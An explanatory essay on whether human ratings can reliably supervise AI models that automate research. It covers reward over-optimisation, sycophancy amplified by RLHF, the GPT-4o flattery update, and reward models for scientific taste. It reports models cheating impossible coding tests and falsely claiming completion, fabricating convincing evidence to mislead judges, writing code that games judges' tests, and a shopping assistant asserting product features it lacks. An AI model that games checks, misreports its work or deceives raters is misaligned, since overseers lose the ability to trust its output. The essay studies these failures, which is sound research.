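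Casper and colleagues say that in practice the majority wins. That may be unfair to the minority, but it does not show that anyone judged badly. Whether the experiment in proposal B will work is a question of fact, and reviewers with different aims could all answer it correctly. The social-choice argument therefore gives no reason to think people cannot judge how well a proposal serves a given aim.

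### Errors that survive review

None of the four arguments explains why hard-to-supervise work should be worse than other work once training begins. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, because those lower the score, and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them, and further training may make them even harder to find.

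People who hold this view expect AI models to make some mistakes that people would not think to look for. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people do, which puts pressure on reviewers to read quickly. And because many agents share the same training, their papers may all contain the same mistake.

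Current models do make such errors, though many are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a funder reading a proposal has no such knowledge.

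Some critics of plans to automate AI safety research add that reviewers' biases are predictable. If reviewers reliably prefer work that flatters their own theories, a model can score better by flattering them than by being right. These critics expect the same models to make real breakthroughs in mathematics and produce polished but empty work in fields where checking is hard. They also see a weakness in any method that relies on the model to point out problems, because a reviewer can usually check a flaw the model names but not its assurance that there are no others.

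These arguments are plausible, and the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues observed with summaries has the same cause. But they are about the direction in which training pushes a model, not how far it goes before somebody notices.

### How well people judge science

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI can safely automate alignment research, thinks the pessimists fail to distinguish two kinds of research. People evaluate empirical science fairly well, he argues, and much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science. Companies will also want AI that can do those sciences, so they have a commercial reason to work out how to evaluate it. He is more worried about research that resembles philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much and people's record is worse.

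One critic objected that ordinary science depends on thinking that is hard to check. The critic had found two figures for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds, and thought the first actually measured how quickly the chemical drifts away. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. Somebody had to notice that one experiment had not measured what the researchers thought it had.

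Carlsmith agreed that science needs such insights, but his distinction is about how people can evaluate an idea, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, others can design an experiment to test this. On his account, Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance that people could still evaluate, because it made predictions and had a precise mathematical form.

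This is a good answer to the claim that people cannot judge research at all. It helps the funder less, because it depends on experiments that come after the idea. Experiments corrected physicists' mistake about the aether, but as Bowkis and colleagues note, they correct mistakes less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Physicists eventually rejected bad theories, but this does not show that a panel of physicists could have picked the right ones in advance. Some research on experts suggests that intuition becomes reliable mainly where feedback is regular and prompt, and a funder of three-year projects gets feedback that is neither.

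Another reply is that the judgements are poor but don't have to be good. Manning describes RLHF as a useful approximation that in practice deals with style and performance, not the full complexity of human values. Science funders already rely on imperfect judgements. If reviewers pick the better of two proposals 60% of the time, a funder who follows their advice will back more good projects than one who tosses a coin.

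A 60% record on ordinary proposals is enough to make reviewers worth consulting about other people's work, because those people get only a few attempts and little feedback on each. A model in training can write thousands of proposals and have each one scored by a reward model fitted to the same reviewers' choices. If it finds the kinds of proposal that the reviewers consistently overrate, the 60% figure will no longer describe how well they judge its work.

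## Do rating errors cancel out, or does training exploit them?

A panel of reviewers can be far more accurate than any of its members. If each reviewer picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A developer who can afford enough ratings can therefore average out most random errors. But when each reviewer is right less than half the time, as in the earlier panel with 45% accuracy per member, a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer.

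Real reviewers may be better than a coin toss on some proposals and worse on others. Imagine that they are right 65% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs, but only 45% of the time on the rest, where the better proposal uses an unfamiliar method. Each reviewer is still right 60% of the time overall, so their individual records look the same as before. Their majorities do not:

| Reviewers voting | Right 60% of the time on every pair | Right 65% of the time on most pairs, 45% on unfamiliar ones |
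|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 75% |

In the last column, the largest panel does worse than the panel of 101 because it is almost certain to reject the better proposal when the method is unfamiliar. Smaller panels sometimes get those pairs right by luck.

### How many raters are worth paying for

Averaging scores has a similar limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average of $n$ ratings is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

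$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between raters' errors is just 0.1, ten raters are worth about five independent ones and a hundred are worth about nine, so a funder who adds ninety reviewers to an existing ten gains the equivalent of about four independent reviewers. No number of raters can be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones, which in this case is ten.

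The funder can't calculate $\rho$ from the ratings alone. Reviewers may agree because they all recognise a good proposal or because they all overrate the same things. To tell which, the funder needs some proposals whose quality is known. Disagreement can also be hard to interpret, as a recent study of psychiatrists shows.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. The models were replying to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or addiction. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

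The researchers measured inter-rater reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly, and by convention researchers call values below 0.40 poor. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (whether the reply made clear what an AI can't do) to 0.295 for active listening. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked encouraging suicide, self-harm or psychotic symptoms, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

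If the disagreement were random, more psychiatrists would solve the problem. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters, where $r_1$ is the reliability of one:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

For three raters, it predicts a reliability of 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening, which matches what Jafari and colleagues calculated from their data. To reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, a developer would need 8 psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries, which would be expensive but possible.

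However, a reliable average is only one that another panel from the same population would roughly reproduce, and it may still be a standard that nobody holds. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists, they found three different clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if the person closed the chat. The third stressed cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional.

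Few replies did so, and the third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries. The third also gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the first psychiatrist rated 4. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8 respectively, so training a model on the midpoint would push it towards a standard of about 3, which neither of them had defended. Hiring 32 psychiatrists would estimate the midpoint more precisely, but the midpoint would still depend on how many of them shared each philosophy.

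The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so the researchers could not measure how often a psychiatrist would contradict their own earlier rating. The interviews came after the rating, when people may describe their reasons as more orderly than they were. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more experts.

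Their measure also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who always scored replies one point lower than a colleague did would still rank them the same way, and RLHF usually uses comparisons. Some of the poor reliability might therefore disappear in ordinary preference data, but comparisons would not settle whether a reply with an explicit reminder is better than a warmer one without it.

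Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping the ratings from each approach separate. They also recommend that a deployed model act more cautiously where experts disagree. The research funder could similarly record which reviewers want dependable results and which want breakthroughs, so that whoever chooses between the two standards knows they are making that choice.

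### Choosing a high score also chooses error

Averaging affects how accurate the ratings are before training begins. Training then searches for outputs that score highly, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The simplest form of this search is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ outputs and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

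Suppose the funder's model writes 100 proposals whose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The score of each proposal is its quality plus an independent error that is also normally distributed. If there were no error, the winner would on average be 2.5 units better than a typical proposal. With error, the winner scores higher but is less good:

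| Spread of the errors | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same as the spread of quality | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Twice the spread of quality | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind this pattern. When quality and error both average zero, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

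$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the errors. When the two are equal, half of the winner's score is quality. When the errors vary twice as much, only a fifth of it is.

Better ratings help in this case. If the errors come from independent reviewers, averaging four ratings halves the spread of the errors and raises the winner's quality from 1.1 to 1.8. Choosing from more proposals also helps. When errors and quality have equal spreads, the best of 10,000 proposals would be 2.7 units better than average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. The winner's score overstates its quality, but choosing by score never makes the choice worse. This conclusion assumes that extreme errors are very rare and that errors are unrelated to quality.

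### Rare, very large errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, as with personal wealth. Suppose one proposal in a thousand has a feature that makes the reward model overrate it, usually by 10 points but occasionally by 100 or 1,000. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals will usually not have this feature. Among a million proposals, about a thousand will have it, and the most overrated of these will score highest. Its quality will be about average, so selecting it will bring almost no benefit.

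Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the required score rises, the expected quality of the outputs that reach it falls back to that of an output picked at random if quality and error are independent and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality. If the errors have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, expected quality can keep rising without limit.

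RLHF usually penalises a model for drifting from the starting model, but this does not guarantee that training won't exploit rating errors. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward by very rarely producing an enormously overrated output. It behaves like the starting model the rest of the time, so it incurs almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it.

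Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed, and a program that searched for high-scoring strings found none extreme enough to cause this kind of failure. But they warn that future reward models may differ, and they think the assumption of independence is probably false in practice.

### When quality falls as the score rises

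If rating errors depend on the quality of the work, selecting more strongly for high ratings can make the work worse than it was before training. For example, a reward model trained on short answers may have learned that more detail is better. Training against it adds useful detail at first but later adds padding, because the reward model's training data included no answers that were too long.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this reversal with summaries in 2020, and Gao and colleagues measured it systematically two years later. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao's team replaced people with a large reward model built for InstructGPT. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

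The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept climbing. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the curve followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from the starting model. (It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity that the drift penalty limits on average.) The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the price of drifting in the RLHF formula. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. If answers were at their best when the developer picked the top 1 of 100, they would be no better than unselected answers at about the top 1 of five million. The researchers proposed this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened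 with 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

These curves have become the standard picture of over-optimisation, but they include only one source of it. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as correct by definition, so the curves reflect a reward model's errors in imitating its raters but not the raters' own errors. The researchers named this omission as the main limitation of their work.

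*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The expected value of the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$ too.

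Aouad and colleagues also added random errors to the labels, so that about a third differed from the gold model's true preference. The gain still followed the same curve, though a little less closely. This is some of the best evidence that training can tolerate a lot of random error. But every label still came from one gold model, so an error in that model's preferences would have gone unnoticed however many comparisons they collected.

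### How training enlarges a shared bias

Sycophancy is a useful test case for errors that raters share. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief.

Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before training. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake, the Bradley-Terry formula gives agreement a reward advantage of about 0.41. With a drift penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, and the model ends up agreeing 94% of the time. If 60% of raters preferred the correction instead, the same training would reduce agreement to less than 1%.

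When raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, training teaches the model to consistently give the one the majority chose. This removes the effect of the 40 mistaken votes if the majority is right, but if the majority is wrong, the model learns to give the worse answer even though raters only mildly preferred it.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training increases a behaviour if it is more common in the model's high-reward outputs than in its outputs overall. They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

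As $n$ increased, best-of-$n$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. So the reward models usually scored truthful answers higher here, but a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss a large group of questions on which training made the model worse. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and training might exploit the detector's mistakes.

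### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI discovered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of these ratings, so how much they contributed remains uncertain.

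Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few expert testers who knew the model well said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. Testing the model on more users would probably have given the same result with greater statistical confidence, because users shared a liking for agreement.

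OpenAI recognised the mistake within days because anyone could read the replies and complain about them. Reviewers would not complain about a model that flattered their favourite theories in a research proposal.

### Wrong answers that look right

People can recognise flattery once they look for it, but they find it harder to recognise when training has made an answer more convincing without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

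The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers about passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the passages, the researchers trained one model on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and another on judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected without a time limit. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they imitated a hurried judge by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

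| Training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve much in any of the three cases. With the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can produce large changes in behaviour.

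The second row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that averaging will help. Judges were wrong about 42.9% of that model's answers before RLHF and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than chance. If each judge had the same accuracy on every question and erred independently, a majority of 101 would have been right about 93% of the time before training and about 4% afterwards. Real judges would not fit those assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how training can lower judges' accuracy from above 50%, where adding votes makes the majority more reliable, to below 50%, where it makes the majority less reliable.

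The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but after RLHF the invented evidence included plausible statistics, and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the judges' own tests but failed more thorough ones. Judges could not easily follow this code, so they relied even more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

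When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's answers improved and misled the judges much less often. Reinforcement learning itself is therefore unlikely to have been the cause. The result suggests that the cause was the reward, which a longer deadline for the final judges would not have changed.

The experiment does not show that RLHF always has this effect. The models had about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024. The judges had little time and made many mistakes from the start, and the programming reward was an imitation of human feedback. Wen and colleagues did not test more capable judges or ask for feedback more detailed than right or wrong. Summaries remain a counterexample, since people who could check them against a short original judged that RLHF had made them better.

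In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar change in a shopping assistant trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant was told that the cheapest product had it, told that the product lacked it, or told nothing either way. After training, the assistant claimed more often that the product had the feature. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had been told nothing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had been told that the feature was missing.

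Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers to estimate what it had learned about each product. Training had weakened the link between those probabilities and the model's claims more than it had damaged the probabilities. In such a case, the remedy is to stop rewarding the false claim, and more product information would do little. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators of such assistants see a simulated result of the customer's decision before giving their rating. A shop can simulate what happens when a television turns out to lack a feature, because the facts about the television are known. The funder has no comparable simulator for a new line of research.

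### How persuasive models have become

The models in these experiments were weak by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models against skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policy questions and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment, an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

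The AI models' advantage seems to come from the volume of information. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached for another eight hours. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

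Listeners also failed to notice which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought they had been lied to. RLHF could exploit this kind of error, because a rater who can't tell true claims from false ones will reward both.

The study is only indirect evidence about training. The researchers told the models to persuade, whereas a model writing research proposals gets no such instruction. They measured changes of opinion on public policy, which has no agreed set of correct answers, and the listeners were members of the public, not specialists judging work in their own field. The study does show that current models can already out-argue very capable people in writing, so training on approval would not have to create that ability, only make models use it more often.

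Limiting length is an easy precaution. Kenton and colleagues had to restrict their AI critic to 150 words for a similar reason, and a funder could also limit the length of proposals, though this might leave out details that reviewers need.

Time mattered even more than length. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Raters in RLHF usually judge a response within minutes of reading it, when a persuasive argument affects them most.

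## Can a judgement made now stand in for a result that comes years later?

Suppose the research funder stops asking reviewers and rewards its model only for proposals that succeed. Even if every project finishes in two years, the model can learn from only two rounds of its own proposals in five years. At that rate, a training run of 600 steps, which is not unusually long, would take 1,200 years.

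Spending more does not add rounds of learning. If the funder pays for 1,000 projects at once instead of ten, it can better distinguish good proposals from lucky ones. If it starts a new batch every month, results will arrive monthly from the end of year two, but each will concern a proposal that the model wrote two years earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) make the same point about computing in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments. A longer run allows more rounds, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. The best model they tested matched expert researchers in less than half the computing time, but they had chosen the tasks for their quick feedback.

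The number of rounds matters because each one gives the funder a chance to correct the reward. After the first round, the funder can fit a reward model to the results and train against it. Training will then produce proposals that the reward model overrates, as it did with summaries, and the funder will not find out for another two years.

The funder therefore needs a substitute for its own results. It could learn from the results of other people's past work, predict the results of new work, or simulate them. The simplest substitute is a reviewer's opinion of the proposal. One experiment has compared such opinions with the results researchers got when they did the work.

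### Scores before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one research idea each. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All 43 were ideas for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers did not know whether a person or the AI had written their idea, and they were not allowed to change its central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 before anyone tried them, and 58 reviewers scored the finished papers.

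| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, and lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, their lower final scores could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why their scores fell so much further than the human ones. A reward model fitted to the first set of scores would have favoured the AI ideas.

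The human ideas' average scores mostly stayed the same, but this doesn't show that reviewers had judged those ideas well, because individual scores can rise and fall without changing the average. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was only 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas. These are rough estimates. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and random error in the reviews would make any real correlation look weaker.

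The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons with other methods, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable measures. One AI idea excited a reviewer because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages. Those ratings were too expensive, so the researcher used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer of the paper criticised the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened with six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the overall finding.

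This is direct evidence that a judgement made now can be a poor substitute for one made later, even when the wait is only three months. However, the later scores were also opinions of a four-page paper, and they don't measure whether anyone found the work useful in the following years. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of past research instead of opinions about ideas.

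### Learning from papers that people have already cited

The largest attempt to do this uses citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, pairing papers from the same subfield and a similar time. The paper with more citations counted as better, provided that its lead was at least eight citations and at least 30% of its own total. Physics accounted for 83% of the pairs.

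The researchers then trained language models to read the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers, reason about them, and choose the one with more citations. Citation counts provided a verifiable reward for a fuzzy question, and the researchers didn't have to wait for it because the citations had already accumulated.

Training raised the accuracy of a judge with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs of papers. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, scored 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%. On papers from 2025, after the period the training pairs covered, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

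Part of this ability carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics. The judges also improved when both papers in a pair had a link to the same academic, so recognising famous authors does not explain all of the improvement.

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller judge, with four billion parameters, to train a second model to propose research. This model read a highly cited paper and wrote several ideas for follow-up work. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With eight ideas, for example, an idea that won five of its seven comparisons would earn 0.71.

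Three leading AI models decided by majority vote whether a model's ideas had more potential after training than before. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the ideas built on papers from later in 2025. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Si and colleagues' AI ideas had also looked better than the ideas they were compared with until researchers tried them, so these percentages don't show that the trained model's ideas were better research.

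The citation data may also have contributed less to these results than it appears. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of comparisons, and 70.5% of those for the later papers. Most of the advantage over an even split therefore came from training against an AI judge, whether or not it had learned from citations.

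### Do citations measure quality?

Citations show whether other researchers used or at least mentioned a paper, which a reviewer of a proposal cannot know. But citations depend on much besides quality. A sound result in a small field, for instance, has few people to cite it. In one example from Tong and colleagues, their judge correctly predicted that a paper on an optimisation algorithm would be cited more than one on making training data, partly on the grounds that such algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm works.

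Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive. But for the 2025 papers, they used counts from July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The 83.1% therefore measures how well the judge predicts early citations. The researchers acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first.

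The judge's accuracy at predicting peer reviewers' scores for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%. The researchers present this as evidence that its judgement is general. It could equally mean that citations and review scores reflect some of the same tastes. If so, a funder who replaced reviewers with this judge would keep some of the reviewers' biases.

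Another problem is that the judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually report findings, while a proposal has none yet. *TastyBench*, a research update posted on LessWrong in December 2025, tried to remove this information. It used an AI model to rewrite the abstracts of 38 reinforcement learning papers as ideas without results, then asked leading models which papers would gain citations faster. All the models did poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The test was harder than Tong and colleagues' in other ways too, because every paper was on the same narrow topic and had at least 20 citations.

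*TastyBench* itself calls citation speed a flawed measure. The measure may reflect a team's prestige or computing budget, and it covers only published papers, most of which report successes. Training on such papers exposes a model to few of the ideas that failed. The funder's own records would include failures, but only among proposals that earlier reviewers had accepted.

Other records have similar faults. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) labels work in eight fields by the standing of the journal that published it. This label is available sooner than citations, but it records what editors and reviewers accepted.

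Even a fairly good label can become a bad reward. For example, a model trained to get citations could learn to choose fashionable topics and make broad claims.

### Learning one researcher's taste

A single citation count also combines the preferences of people who want different things from research. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept those preferences separate. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas on a five-point scale for how much they liked them. The team trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings, then used it to train a small model to write ideas for that researcher.

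The reward models learned these tastes fairly well. On pairs of new ideas, they agreed with the first researcher 76.6% of the time and with the second 80.0% of the time. Other reward models, trained on ratings from three AI models, agreed with the two researchers on only 46% to 67% of pairs. Those models also read a summary of earlier research, so the comparison is not exact. Still, their lower agreement is a reason for caution about Tong and colleagues' second experiment, in which only AI models judged the ideas.

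The effect on the ideas themselves is less clear. The first researcher preferred the personalised model's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30. That makes 36 of 60 in total, and tossing a coin would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also more than a year old, though probably a much larger model.

Gu and colleagues took precautions against the kind of exploitation seen in other reward models. A separate model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that confident wording would not raise the score. Another AI judge deducted points for faults such as presenting hoped-for results as established. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, preferred the full version's ideas to those from a version without this judge in 69 of 76 comparisons.

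A model like this could save a researcher from reading hundreds of unsuitable ideas. But it predicts which ideas someone will like, not which will succeed, so it doesn't shorten the wait for results. Gu and colleagues say that judging the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

For a funder who wants successful projects, a better label is whether an idea worked. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained a system to predict which of two ideas would do better in experiments. The system was right 63.6% of the time in one test, and the paper suggests using it as a reward model.

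Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked for more detailed predictions in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They collected 288 proposed code changes for eight old machine-learning competitions, some meant to improve the score and some to lower it. They gave five leading models the code and the proposed change, asked them to predict the new score, and compared the predictions with the real results.

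The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the idea that the model ranks highest delivers on average $\sqrt{R^2}$, or about 70%, of the gain from the best idea. That is good enough to decide which experiments to run first, but Bansal and colleagues conclude that it is not good enough to replace them.

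The models also underestimated large changes, which a funder looking for breakthroughs would particularly want to recognise. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a change of about 1.2 standard deviations. Accuracy ranged from an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and the funder would not know in advance which of these its own field resembled.

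Records of past experiments can help models predict which changes will work. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models lessons drawn from more than 2,600 records of earlier experiments. This raised the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of untried changes by 0.27 when the records came from the same kind of experiment. In searches with a fixed number of trials, it increased the best gain by 15.8%, or by 11.6% when the records came from other kinds of experiment. But these experiments averaged only about 66 hours of computing on one chip, so a laboratory could collect thousands of results, while a funder of three-year projects might need decades to collect as many.

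### Practising on events that have already happened

Forecasting researchers avoid the wait by replaying the past. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) chose a date, collected news published before it, and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The model in training saw only the earlier news and gave a probability $p$. A separate model used later news to establish whether the event had happened. The reward was

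$$y\,\log p + (1-y)\,\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This rule rewards honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% earns −0.61 on average, while one who exaggerates to 90% earns −0.76, because the heavy loss when the event fails to happen outweighs the small gains when it happens.

After training on 5,120 questions, a model with 32 billion parameters did much better on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the model was hardly better than that before training. A model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training.

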